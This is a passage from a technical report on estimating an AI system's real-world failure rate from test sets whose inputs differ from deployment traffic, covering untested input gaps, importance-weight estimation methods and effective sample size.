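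Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, turned this into a proof about learning. Their learner gets labeled examples from one distribution and unlabeled examples from another, and must produce a classifier that works on the second. The proof uses evenly spaced points on a line, with all the labeled examples on odd-numbered points and all the deployment inputs on even-numbered ones. Every interval contains nearly equal shares of the two distributions, so comparing them by intervals would make them look almost identical. Yet they share no points, so covariate shift holds whatever the labels on the even points are.

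Now suppose the labels are test results, with a pass at every odd point. The system could pass at every even point or fail at every even point. Both cases produce the same test results and the same deployment log, so every method gives the same answer in both. Ben-David and colleagues show that for any learning method and any sample sizes, there is a labeling for which the classifier has at least a 50% chance of being wrong on half or more of the deployment inputs.

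The argument carries over to confidence bounds. If the system fails at every even point, a 95% upper bound on the failure rate has to equal 100% in at least 95% of test sets. The test sets are no different if the system passes at those points, so the bound will be 100% just as often. By the same reasoning, when only a share ε of deployment is uncovered, a valid bound can rarely be lower than the weighted failures on covered inputs plus ε without further information.

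A very small overlap does not solve the evaluator's problem. If P gave the even points a combined probability of one in a billion, the support condition would hold and the plain estimator would be unbiased. But a set of 10,000 tests would almost certainly contain no even point, and the estimate would be zero. The estimator would be right on average only because, in an extremely rare test set, a single failure would get a weight of a billion.

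Adding more tests of the kinds already covered doesn't help either. *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025) illustrates this with a simulation in which inputs had five features and one point of interest lay outside the support of the source distribution. With source samples of 100 to 10,000, the estimate at that point was no better than one that ignored the source sample.

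Free-text prompts resemble the odd and even points. Ben-David and colleagues remark that when the set of possible inputs is much larger than the samples, the same input is unlikely to occur in both samples, so any pattern of labels is consistent with covariate shift. They also examined the assumptions that the input distributions are similar and that some single classifier in a known family does well on both. These two assumptions together are enough without covariate shift, but covariate shift combined with only one of them is not. An evaluator without graded deployment data cannot verify that such a classifier exists, so some untestable assumption remains.

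### Testing, restricting or extrapolating

The table shows the results of several ways of handling the long-document requests. The limits are calculated as if the measured failure rates in the four tested categories were exact, so a real confidence bound would be higher in every row.

| Response | Upper limit on R | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the gap | 1.37% | Nothing about long documents |
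| Run 300 long-document tests, with no failures | 0.38% | The new tests resemble real requests |
| Refuse documents of more than 50 pages | 0.37% | The limit works and other requests stay the same |
| Accept them from one user in ten | 0.47% | These users send no more long documents than others |
| Assume the failure rate rises by at most 0.1 points per page | 0.43% | The assumed slope is correct |

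When an untested kind of input makes up a small share of deployment, a few tests can greatly reduce the most it could add to R. Suppose long documents make up 1% of requests. Without any tests, they could add up to 1 percentage point. If ten tests produce no failures, the failure rate on long documents is below 26% with 95% confidence, so they add at most 0.26 points. If 300 tests produce no failures, the rate is below 1% and they add at most 0.01 points. The new tests have to represent the real requests, so prompts sampled from the log are the best source. Ten contracts from a single law firm would be poor evidence of the failure rate on the scanned medical records that other users upload.

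If the operator refuses long documents, the evaluator does not need to know how the model handles them. The test set covers the remaining requests, so the self-normalized estimate of 0.37% is correct for them. A filter that lets 2% of long documents through leaves an uncovered share of 0.02%. The restriction may also change what people ask. Some users will split a 60-page document into pieces, and their requests will differ from the shorter prompts in the test set.

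In experiments on training decision systems, Sachdeva and colleagues got poor results when they forbade every untested action, and they suspect that the best actions were often among those forbidden. Limiting the total probability of untested actions worked well. An operator can do something similar by accepting long documents from only one user in ten, which keeps ε to about 0.1% and gives the evaluator real requests to grade.

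Extrapolation keeps the deployment as it is and runs no new tests, but it replaces them with an assumption about f. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, assume that the expected outcome cannot change faster than a chosen rate L, a property known as Lipschitz smoothness. For any uncovered input x and any covered input x′ at a distance d(x, x′),

f(x) ≤ f(x′) + L · d(x, x′)

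The tightest limit comes from the covered input that makes the right-hand side smallest. Suppose the model fails on 1% of test prompts with close to 50 pages, and the uncovered documents average 100 pages. If each extra page adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate, the average failure rate on the uncovered documents is at most 1% + 50 × 0.1% = 6%. These documents then add at most 0.06 percentage points to R, and the limit on R is 0.43%. If each extra page can add up to 1 percentage point, the limit on their failure rate is 51% and the limit on R is 0.88%. Khan and colleagues recommend varying L in this way to see how much the conclusion depends on it.

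Covered data can show that a value of L is too small, but not that it is large enough for inputs outside the tests. In an experiment on a yeast data set with eight features, each scaled from 0 to 1, Khan and colleagues checked whether a model fitted to the covered data satisfied the assumed limit. With L = 2, it did in 99.5% of samples of 5,000 but in only about 11% of samples of 10,000. Values of 3 and above passed at every sample size, but they restrict the results much less. With L = 5, the result for one input places no limit on the result for another that differs from it by 0.2 in a single feature.

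It is also harder to state a confidence level for the smoothness bound than for the worst-case bound. The worst-case bound requires only a count of uncovered inputs, for which confidence intervals are standard. The smoothness bound requires the value of f at particular covered inputs. Estimates of single values converge slowly, and Khan and colleagues say the usual methods for confidence intervals probably don't apply as a result. Stronger smoothness does not make up for poor coverage. *Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) proves that when the test distribution thins out too fast where deployment inputs lie, even a function with arbitrarily many bounded derivatives cannot be estimated at a good rate. The positive results assume overlap as well as smoothness. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes one for classifiers that copy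 the label of the nearest example, and this result requires a bound on the ratio between the two distributions.

A regression model that predicts failures from features also extrapolates, and this is harder to notice because its predictions for untested inputs look like any others. When Sachdeva and colleagues removed some of the model's features, the methods that relied on it performed substantially worse. The method that capped exposure was unaffected because it used no model.

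Khan and colleagues also consider assuming monotonicity, for example that patients with a higher risk score have worse outcomes on average. This assumption gives a useful upper limit on R only when the missing inputs are easier than some that the evaluator has tested. If the failure rate rises with document length and the tests stop at 50 pages, the failure rate on longer documents is at least 1%. This raises the lower limit on R from 0.366% to 0.376% but leaves the upper limit unchanged.

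A different monotonicity assumption applies to the weights. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2024) covers the case where an evaluator has estimated the weights but trusts only their order. The bound is the highest failure rate among all deployment distributions within a chosen distance of P whose true weights never decrease as the estimated weights increase.

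They tried this on prediction intervals calibrated on white wines and applied to red ones, with a target of 90% coverage. Intervals based on the estimated weights missed the true value too often. Worst-case intervals were extremely wide without the constraint, and with it they reached 90% coverage at a moderate width. But the weights of every distribution they consider average exactly 1 under P, so none contains any uncovered inputs. The constraint protects against errors in the weights of tested kinds of input, and the long documents would still add their full 1% to the bound.

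## Estimating the weights from unlabeled deployment data

For kinds of input that the tests cover, the evaluator needs two samples of inputs to estimate the weights, one from the test distribution and one from deployment. Neither sample needs to be graded, so both can be large. Before release, nobody has used the new system, so the deployment sample has to come from another source.

### Where the deployment sample comes from

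Traffic to an earlier model is usually the closest substitute for the new model's own. It contains too few of the tasks that only the new model can do, because people were using a weaker system. In a long conversation, the user's later messages also respond to the earlier model's replies. To see how much such differences matter, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from both GPT-5.2's deployment and its own, and compared how often it misbehaved. With a perfect copy of the production environment, their largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They caution against expecting the same accuracy when a release adds major new abilities. They sampled from a long period to capture seasonal uses, but later analysis suggested that the most recent traffic would have been better. Their log also left out temporary chats and users who had not allowed OpenAI to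 use their data, and those people may ask about more sensitive things.

A pilot shows how people use the new model itself, with its real tools and interface, but pilot users are often enthusiasts. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compares light and heavy users of Bing Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, and finds that programming made up 5.1% of the light users' conversations and 8.9% of the heavy users'. If the pilot drew heavy users and the release went to light ones, programming prompts would get about 1.7 times the weight they should.

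Evaluators outside the company usually have only public chat logs. WildChat's million conversations come from people who used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free and agreed to publication. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a research demo that let visitors choose among models, and its conversations date from April to August 2023. *RAW* (2026) points out that WildChat's release includes timestamps and scrambled IP addresses, while the LMSYS release has neither timestamps nor user identifiers. An evaluator therefore cannot tell whether 5,000 LMSYS prompts came from 5,000 people or from 50. *ShareChat* (2025) covers five assistants very unevenly. One of its analyses uses 101,989 conversations with ChatGPT and 946 with Claude.

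The topic mix in these logs can differ greatly from a commercial assistant's. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that heavy users dominate WildChat and that their demographics are unknown. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found that, even among light users, creative writing made up 21.6% of WildChat conversations and 3.5% of Copilot's, while travel made up 0.6% and 3.2%. Switching from one log to the other would change the weight on creative writing by a factor of about six.

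*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that about 67% of the conversations in its WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and that 3% consisted of a single greeting. When Sheahan and Carroll used the sample to predict misbehavior in ChatGPT, the errors were about 37 times larger for the categories most related to agentic work than for the rest. In the four-category example, weights estimated from a log like WildChat would be almost zero for agentic tasks, although those tasks account for 20 of the 37 weighted failures.

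Published statistics can sometimes replace a deployment log. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together make up nearly 80% of conversations, and that programming makes up a relatively small share. An evaluator can use these shares as weights after sorting the tests by the same topic definitions, but the shares don't measure differences within a topic, such as prompt length.

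### Category counts

The simplest way to get weights is to count prompts, as in the four-category example. The evaluator sorts the test prompts and a random sample of deployment prompts into the same categories and divides each category's deployment share by its test share.

Suppose the evaluator has 5,000 unlabeled deployment prompts, of which 1,000 are agentic tasks. The 20% share has a standard error of

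√(0.2 × 0.8 / 5,000) ≈ 0.57 percentage points

Dividing by the 5% share of the tests gives a weight of 4 with a standard error of about 0.11. Sampling error in all four shares contributes a standard error of about 0.005 percentage points to the estimated failure rate, compared with 0.10 points from having so few failures. These figures assume 5,000 independent prompts. If the prompts came from 50 customers, each sending 100 of a single kind, the standard error of the share would be 5.7 points, and the weight could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 6.3.

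Sorting errors can distort the estimate more than sampling error does. Suppose the sorting model files 5% of everyday questions under agentic tasks, in both samples. Agentic tasks now appear to make up 750 of the tests and 21.5% of the log, so their weight falls from 4 to 2.87. The estimate drops from 0.37% to about 0.32%, because a third of the "agentic" tests are now easy everyday questions, compared with 7% of the "agentic" deployment prompts. Using the same sorter on both samples does not prevent this. The evaluator should check a few hundred of its decisions by hand, particularly in small categories with large weights.

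Very fine categories also fail, because each contains too few sampled prompts to estimate its weight precisely. With 1,000 equally common categories, a sample of 5,000 prompts has about five in each, and a count of five has a relative standard error of 45%.

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses category counts to estimate weights for agents that operate a phone. Each app's weight is its frequency in unlabeled deployment data divided by its frequency in the graded data. *CORA* then clips the weights, replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. The same formula can also account for the operating system, device, screen layout and language.

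### A classifier for test and deployment prompts

A classifier needs no categories. It can work from embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes so that prompts with similar content get similar lists. The evaluator trains it to predict which sample a prompt came from, and converts its predictions into weights:

1. Combine the two samples, label the test prompts 0 and the deployment prompts 1, and divide them at random into five parts.
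2. Train the classifier on four of the parts.
3. For each test prompt in the fifth part, compute s, the predicted probability that it came from deployment.
4. Compute w = (n_test / n_deploy) · s / (1 − s), where n_test and n_deploy are the numbers of test and deployment prompts in the four training parts.
5. Repeat until each part has been the fifth part once.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. In the combined data, the odds that prompt x came from deployment are n_deploy · Q(x) to n_test · P(x), so s/(1 − s) equals w(x) times n_deploy/n_test. With 10,000 tests and 5,000 deployment prompts, there are 500 agentic tests and 1,000 agentic deployment prompts, so the correct s for an agentic task is 2/3 and its odds are 2. Multiplying by 10,000/5,000 gives the weight of 4. Omitting this factor would halve every weight, which matters only for the plain estimate.

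#### Calibration

The formula treats s as a true probability, so the classifier must be calibrated. For example, about 90% of the prompts that get s = 0.9 must come from deployment. If an overconfident classifier gives agentic tasks s = 0.8 instead of 0.67, their weight becomes 8 and the plain estimate rises from 0.37% to 0.57%. The classifier's accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because the classifier still assigns each prompt to the same sample. Errors matter most when s is close to one. With equal sample sizes, raising s from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the weight from 19 to 99. *KMM-CP* (2026) describes this sensitivity to calibration as a weakness of the method, along with highly variable weights when the samples overlap little.

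The evaluator can calibrate a classifier without grades by setting aside some prompts from both samples, grouping them by s, and comparing each group's average s with its actual share of deployment prompts. The evaluator then fits a rising curve to these points and uses it to turn raw predictions into calibrated ones.

#### Held-out prompts

Every test needs a weight from a classifier that did not train on it. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses this kind of fold-by-fold fitting. A flexible classifier can memorize its training prompts, and might then give s = 0.02 to every test it has seen. Each weight would be about 0.04, the plain estimate would be 0.009%, and the self-normalized estimate would be 0.22%, the same as the raw failure rate. Near-copies in different folds cause the same problem, so tests made from one template should go into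 the same fold, as should all prompts from one user.

#### Near-perfect separation

If the classifier tells the samples apart almost perfectly on held-out prompts, the evaluator should not use its weights. In the example, calling every prompt a test would be right 67% of the time, and the best classifier that uses only the category would be right 70% of the time. At 99% accuracy, a few tests that look like real use determine the estimate, as with OpenAI's detector. The weights also become arbitrary, because the coefficients of a logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, keep growing during training when a line or plane separates the two samples completely. The size of the weights then depends on when the evaluator stops training. Accuracy on the training prompts is not a useful check, because a linear classifier on 3,000-dimensional embeddings can generally separate any 3,000 prompts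 perfectly, even if they all come from one log.

The evaluator can remove a difference in processing, such as a system prompt attached to only one sample, by preparing both samples in the same way. For other differences, the evaluator drops format cues that don't affect failures and counts untested kinds of request as uncovered.

Kimura and Hino describe telescoping, a technique for distributions that are far apart. It builds a chain of intermediate data sets and multiplies the ratios between neighbors, each of which is easier to fit than the whole ratio. But if hardly any tests resemble real use, even a perfect ratio would put nearly all the weight on a few tests.

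Some authors clip extreme weights instead. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) replaces weights below the 5th percentile or above the 95th with the values at those percentiles. In the example this would be a serious mistake, because agentic tasks are exactly the top 5% of tests by weight. Clipping would cut their weight from 4 to about 1.5 and lower the plain estimate from 0.37% to 0.24%.

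### Fitting the ratio directly

Estimating P and Q separately and then dividing is unreliable, because densities are very hard to estimate in many dimensions and errors in the denominator make the ratio very inaccurate. Three older methods fit the ratio directly. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the test prompts and x′₁, …, x′ₘ the deployment prompts.

Kernel mean matching chooses a weight wᵢ for each test so that the weighted tests have the same average features as deployment:

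minimize ‖ (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ φ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ φ(x′ⱼ) ‖²

Here φ(x) is a list of features of x, which the evaluator never writes out because the calculation needs only a kernel k(x, x′), a measure of similarity between two prompts. The usual choice is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), which falls from one toward zero as the distance between the embeddings grows, at a rate set by the width σ. The evaluator typically also requires the weights to lie between zero and a cap and to average about one. Kimura and Hino note that matching a limited number of averages may not give the true ratio even with unlimited data, and a kernel of this kind avoids this problem by matching infinitely many.

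The output is a list of weights for the tests, with no function that could assign a weight to a new prompt. That makes σ hard to choose, according to Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, because ordinary cross-validation (fitting on part of the data and scoring on the rest) needs such a function. They proposed the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, KLIEP, which fits a function ŵ:

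maximize (1/m) Σⱼ log ŵ(x′ⱼ), subject to (1/n) Σᵢ ŵ(xᵢ) = 1 and ŵ ≥ 0

The objective increases when the weights are large on deployment prompts, and the constraint prevents them from being large everywhere. Maximizing the objective under this constraint minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, from Q to the reweighted test distribution. The function ŵ is a sum of kernels centered on deployment prompts, with nonnegative coefficients. To choose σ, the evaluator fits ŵ with part of the deployment sample left out and keeps the σ that gives the highest average log ŵ on that part. No test prompts are held out, which helps when they are scarce and deployment prompts are plentiful.

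Least-squares importance fitting minimizes the average squared difference between ŵ and the true ratio over the test distribution, ½ E_P[(ŵ − w)²]. The true ratio is unknown, but E_P[ŵ · w] equals E_Q[ŵ], which deployment prompts can estimate. Dropping the term that doesn't depend on ŵ leaves

minimize (1/2n) Σᵢ ŵ(xᵢ)² − (1/m) Σⱼ ŵ(x′ⱼ)

Some versions can be solved exactly with one set of linear equations, but squaring gives very large weights a strong influence on the fit. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) notes that the result varies greatly from sample to sample when the candidate weights have no upper limit.

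If the only feature is the category, all three objectives have the same solution, which is each category's share of the deployment data divided by its share of the test set. They give different answers only when the evaluator pools information across similar prompts, and then the result depends on how the evaluator defines similarity.

### Weights on user-written slices

Chen, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Mandoline*, let the evaluator specify what matters. The evaluator writes slicing functions, each of which answers a yes-or-no question about an input. One might check whether a movie review contains the word "not", or whether a prompt gives the model tools. The procedure then has four steps:

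1. Apply every slicing function to the test and deployment inputs, so that a string of answers, each 1 or −1, represents each input.
2. State which slices are related. Each slice may have a link to at most one other.
3. Split the graded tests in two, and use the first part and the deployment sample to fit the weights.
4. Use those weights to average the results of the second part.

The weight is proportional to exp(δ · g), where g contains the answers and the products of linked pairs. The fit chooses the coefficients δ by the KLIEP criterion:

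maximize (average of δ · g over deployment) − log(average of exp(δ · g) over tests)

Ten slices allow 1,024 combinations of answers, but the fit needs at most 15 coefficients, ten for the slices and five for the linked pairs. The evaluator can also enter an estimate of how often each slicing function is wrong, and the fit corrects for it, which is one way to deal with everyday questions that are put in the wrong slice.

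The method cannot correct for a difference that no slice describes. If the evaluator's only slice is whether a prompt is an agentic task, agentic tests get the correct weight of 4 and all others get 0.8/0.95 = 0.84. The estimate is then 0.34% rather than 0.37% because the slice misses the shift from everyday questions to health advice, and more data would not remove this error.

Splitting the tests leaves few failures for the estimate when failures are rare. In the example, half of the tests would contain about 11. The evaluator can swap the roles of the two parts and average the two estimates, or fit the weights on extra ungraded prompts from the same source as the tests.

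### The methods compared for text

With embeddings, most of these methods have difficulty for the same reason, that embeddings describe far more than the evaluator wants to correct for.

| Method | What it uses | Main difficulty with text |
|---|---|---|
| Category counts | A sorter's labels | Ignores differences within a category |
| Classifier | Embeddings or chosen features | Separates the samples by format, giving extreme weights |
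| Kernel mean matching | Similarity of embeddings | No simple way to choose the kernel width |
| KLIEP | Similarity of embeddings | Forces the average to 1 even when coverage is missing |
| Least-squares fitting | Similarity of embeddings | A few very large weights dominate the fit |
| Slices | Yes-or-no questions | Misses any difference that no question describes |

The three kernel methods depend on distances, which become less informative as dimensions are added. If an embedding has thousands of unrelated components, nearly all pairs of prompts are about equally far apart. With a narrow kernel, each prompt then counts as similar only to itself, while with a wide one, all prompts count as alike and the method matches little more than the overall average. Real embeddings have fewer independent directions than components, so the problem is less severe but remains.

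Chen and colleagues give a related example in which one feature has no effect on the model's performance but takes entirely different values in the two samples. Weighting by all the features gives every test a weight of zero, while weighting by the relevant feature alone gives the right answer.

For a set of 10,000 tests with about two dozen failures, categories or slices are therefore the better main method. They can be based on a handful of features, such as topic, length, language and tool use. A classifier on embeddings is still useful for finding differences that the slices miss. Chen and colleagues also show that a strong classifier can itself serve as a slice.

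### Unbounded weights and matched averages

Many guarantees for fitted ratios assume that the true weights have an upper limit M. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, drop that assumption. First they estimate a relative ratio, which compares Q with a mixture of both distributions:

φ(x) = Q(x) / [(1 − α) P(x) + α Q(x)]

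φ cannot exceed 1/α, however large w is. With α = ½, a weight of 4 gives φ = 1.6 and a weight of 100 gives φ = 1.98. The method then caps φ at a chosen limit and converts back with w = (1 − α)φ / (1 − αφ). The method's theory requires w raised to some power above two to have a finite average under P. This holds in the prompt-length example with the same spread and a higher mean.

Converting φ back to a weight brings back much of the difficulty. If the estimate of φ is 1.96 instead of 1.98, an error of 1%, the weight is 49 instead of 99. With α = ½, φ is twice the s of a classifier trained on equal samples, so the weight is just as sensitive to errors in s near the top of its range. The cutoff limits the resulting errors in the weights but adds some bias. The theory describes how the cutoff should grow with the sample but does not give a single right value for 5,000 prompts.

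Another approach allows errors in individual weights but requires chosen averages to be right. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, train a neural network to output the ratio under two kinds of constraint. The weights must average one over the test distribution, and each chosen feature's weighted average over the tests must equal its average over deployment. A penalty on the squared weights discourages the network from making the estimate depend mostly on a few tests.

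Matched averages are valuable because of what they do to the estimate. Suppose the probability of failure is a weighted sum of the chosen features, f(x) = β₀ + β₁φ₁(x) + … + βₖφₖ(x). The average of ŵ · f over P is then

β₀ + β₁ E_Q[φ₁] + … + βₖ E_Q[φₖ] = R

The estimate is right on average even if every individual weight is wrong, so the features to match are those that predict failure. Matching other features helps little and can make the weights more extreme.

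An evaluator can apply the same idea to weights from any other method. *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2026) starts with a ratio from a classifier or another method and adjusts it until the weighted feature averages match the target, either exactly or within a tolerance. For a single yes-or-no feature, suppose agentic tests have 15% of the total weight and agentic tasks are 20% of deployment. The evaluator multiplies the agentic tests' weights by 20/15 and all others by 80/85. With several overlapping features, the evaluator adjusts for each in turn and repeats until all of them match, which survey statisticians call raking. A tolerance makes sense because the deployment averages have sampling error. If the 20% share has a standard error of 0.57 points, matching it to within 0.01 points gains nothing.

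### Checks on the fitted weights

If the tests cover everything in deployment, the weights should average about one, and in the example the average would rarely fall outside 0.98 to 1.02 by chance. The overconfident classifier described above gives an average of 1.2, and the one that memorized its training prompts gives 0.04. Leaving out the sample-size factor gives 0.5. This check can't detect errors in weights from category counts, KLIEP or constrained networks, because those methods set the average to one.

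The second check, balance, is more informative. The evaluator compares each feature's weighted average over the tests with its average over deployment, including features not used in the fit. With the single agentic slice, the weights average one and the agentic share matches deployment exactly, but health advice makes up 12.6% of the weighted tests and 20% of deployment. That gap is 13 times the standard error of the deployment share, so the evaluator would know that reweighting on this slice alone is not enough. Pairs of features, such as length and tool use, need checking too. Even perfect balance doesn't show that f_P(z) = f_Q(z).

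Finally, the evaluator should repeat the whole calculation with a different method and with different random splits. The estimate depends only on the weights of the failures and, if it is self-normalized, on the sum of all the weights. With 22 failures, the evaluator can list the weight each method gives to each one. If counting gives an agentic failure a weight of 4 and a classifier gives it 40, that prompt adds 0.04 percentage points to the plain estimate under counting and 0.4 under the classifier. Reading the prompt may show why the methods disagree. For example, it may look like a real user's message while the other agentic tests look like benchmark items.

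None of the fitting methods uses the test grades, so the evaluator can choose the main method and any clipping before seeing them, as with the features, and report the other estimates next to the main one. Agreement among the estimates is weaker evidence than it appears if they all use the same log. For example, if the deployment sample comes from WildChat, four methods can give nearly identical estimates that all put almost no weight on agentic tasks.

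## How many tests remain after weighting

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, even when they are exactly correct, because a few heavily weighted tests determine much of the result. In the four-category example, the 500 agentic tests are 5% of the test set but have 20% of the total weight. The effective sample size expresses this loss of precision as a number of tests.

### The effective sample size

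Suppose that the weights are fixed and that the test results are independent, each with the same variance σ². The self-normalized estimate multiplies result i by wᵢ/Σw, so its variance is

σ² · Σw² / (Σw)²

An unweighted average of m tests has variance σ²/m. The two variances are equal when

m = (Σw)² / Σw²

This m is the effective sample size. It equals n when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single test has all the weight. In the example, the weights sum to 10,000 and their squares sum to 1,800 + 3,000 + 2,667 + 8,000 = 15,467, so the 10,000 tests count as about 6,470. The 500 agentic tests account for more than half of the sum of squares.

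As the test set grows, the average weight approaches 1 and the average squared weight approaches its expected value over the test distribution, E_P[w²]. The effective sample size is therefore about n/E_P[w²], which here is about n/1.55. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, prove this convergence whenever E_P[w²] is finite.

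E_P[w²] also limits the error of the estimate. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, show that for any quantity between −1 and 1, the mean squared error of the self-normalized estimate is at most 4 · E_P[w²]/n. In the example, this limits the typical error to 2.5 percentage points, which would be acceptable for an accuracy of 80%. But that limit is nearly seven times the estimated failure rate of 0.37%, so a large effective sample size doesn't by itself make the estimate of a rare failure's rate precise.

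### Counting only the failures

The derivation assumed that every result has the same variance, but agentic tests fail ten times as often as everyday questions. When failures are rare, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the number of failures of each kind. That number has a variance about equal to its expected value, so each observed failure of weight w adds about w² to the variance of the weighted total.

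In the example the weighted total is 37 and the squared weights of the 22 failures add up to 98.5. The standard deviation of the total is √98.5 ≈ 9.9, or 27% of 37. An unweighted count of k failures has a relative standard deviation of 1/√k, so the equivalent number of equally weighted failures is

(Σ w over failures)² / (Σ w² over failures) = 37² / 98.5 ≈ 14

At a failure rate of 0.37%, about 3,760 tests sampled from deployment would produce 14 failures, so the estimate from the 10,000 tests is only as precise as one from 3,760 deployment tests. This is well below the 6,470 calculated from the weights alone, because the failures are concentrated among the heavily weighted tests. If all 22 failures had been on everyday questions, they would count as 22 rather than 14, and the estimate of 0.13% would be as precise as one from 16,700 deployment tests.

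Finer features can reduce both the effective sample size and the effective number of failures. When long agentic tasks were more common in use than in the tests, splitting agentic tasks by length gave weights of 2 for short tasks and 12 for long ones. The effective sample size then fell from 6,470 to 4,260, and the 22 failures counted as 7. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding a feature never raises the large-sample value n/E_P[w²].

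### Distance between the two distributions

Normal distributions show how fast the effective sample size can fall. Let P have mean 0 and Q have mean d, both with a standard deviation of 1. Then

w(x) = exp(dx − d²/2)

E_P[w²] = E_P[exp(2dx − d²)] = exp(2d² − d²) = exp(d²)

The last line uses the fact that exp(tx) has average exp(t²/2) under P. With several independent features, the squared shifts add up. The table gives the result for a shift of half a standard deviation in every feature. The last column is the accuracy of the best possible classifier at telling test inputs from deployment inputs in an equal mixture.

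| Features | d² | E_P[w²] | Effective tests out of 10,000 | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.28 | 7,790 | 60% |
| 5 | 1.25 | 3.49 | 2,870 | 71% |
| 20 | 5 | 148 | 67 | 87% |
| 100 | 25 | 72 billion | none usable | 99.4% |

No single feature in this table looks alarming. But 67 tests would usually contain no failures if the failure rate were 0.37%, and with 100 features the formula gives far less than one test. If a system with 100 such features failed only on inputs whose weight is more than half of E_P[w²], it would fail on about 0.9% of deployment inputs. The chance that 10,000 tests contain any of those inputs is less than one in three million, by an argument that Sanz-Alonso and Wang use to show that a sample of about E_P[w²] can be necessary.

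Sanz-Alonso (2016) points out in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* that the number of features matters only because distributions tend to be further apart when there are more features. If a thousand features had the same distribution in the tests and in deployment, every weight would be one.

Maia Polo and Vicente also tested the practical effect on ten data sets, adding random noise features to those with fewer than 32. They split each data set so that the effective sample size was below 1% of the training set, then trained decision trees with weights. Trees trained on a few selected features with estimated weights often did much better than trees trained on all the features with the true weights. Errors in the weights could not explain the poor results with all the features, so these were mainly due to the loss of effective tests.

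### Test distributions that are too narrow

A difference in spread can be worse than a difference in means. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) shows that, for normal distributions, E_P[w²] is finite only if the standard deviation of the test distribution is more than 1/√2 (about 0.71) times that of the deployment distribution. Below that ratio, the squared weights grow faster in the tails than the density of test inputs falls, so E_P[w²] is infinite and the plain estimate can have infinite variance. This could happen if benchmark prompts are all of similar length but real prompts range from one line to many pages.

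When the ratio of the standard deviations was 0.75, the error of classifiers trained with weighted data fell quickly as the training set grew. When the ratio was 0.3, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points.

An extreme case in the same paper has both distributions centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for the tests and 10 for deployment. The tests cover the center of the deployment distribution, but the weight of the most extreme test grows roughly as n^0.99, where n is the number of tests, so it remains a large part of the total as n grows. With 10,000 tests, the most extreme one typically lies about four of the tests' standard deviations from the center, and about 69% of deployment inputs lie further out, where there are no test results. The overlap condition still holds, and the plain estimate is still unbiased.

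### The Kullback–Leibler criterion

An estimate can be useful even when E_P[w²] is infinite. *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that the number of samples needed is often about exp(D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, which is the average of log w over deployment inputs.

Their theorem has two parts. Suppose first that n = exp(D + t) for some t above zero. For a system that either passes or fails on each input, the expected absolute error of the plain estimate is at most

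√R · [exp(−t/4) + 2 · √Pr_Q(log w > D + t/2)]

where Pr_Q is the probability for a random deployment input. Now suppose instead that n = exp(D − t), and take a system that fails on every input, so that R is 100%. The probability that the plain estimate reaches at least 1 − δ is then at most

exp(−t/2) + Pr_Q(log w ≤ D − t/2) / (1 − δ)

If log w stays close to its average for most deployment inputs, both expressions become small once t is moderately large, so the estimate changes from unreliable to reliable within a narrow range of log n. Below that range, the sampled weights usually add up to too little.

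Both criteria are averages of the weight over deployment inputs. The first, E_P[w²] = Σ P(x) · w(x)² = Σ Q(x) · w(x), is the ordinary average, and the second, exp(D), is the geometric average. A few enormous weights can make the ordinary average huge but hardly change the geometric average, which is never larger. In the four-category example the two averages are 1.55 and 1.20. For the normal distributions they are exp(d²) and exp(d²/2), so 20 shifted features require about 148 tests by the first criterion and 12 by the second. With 100 features the numbers are 72 billion and 270,000.

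Sanz-Alonso recommends a matching effective sample size for cases in which E_P[w²] is infinite. With vᵢ = wᵢ/Σw, it is

n / exp(Σ vᵢ · log(n · vᵢ))

In the example it gives 8,340.

Meeting the smaller requirement is of little help in measuring rare failures. With 20 shifted features, a typical set of 10,000 tests represents about 93% of deployment, which is enough to estimate accuracy to within a few points. But the missing 7% is 19 times as large as a failure rate of 0.37%.

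Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore treat rare events separately, asking when the ratio of the estimate to the true rate is close to one. The required sample size is again exp(D), but D now compares P with the distribution of deployment failures alone. If a prompt and its response count as one input, D is the average of log(w/R) over deployment failures. In the example, exp(D) is about 580, so the 10,000 tests are well above the requirement. If the tests came from deployment itself, exp(D) would be 1/R = 270.

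#### A sharper condition for rare failures

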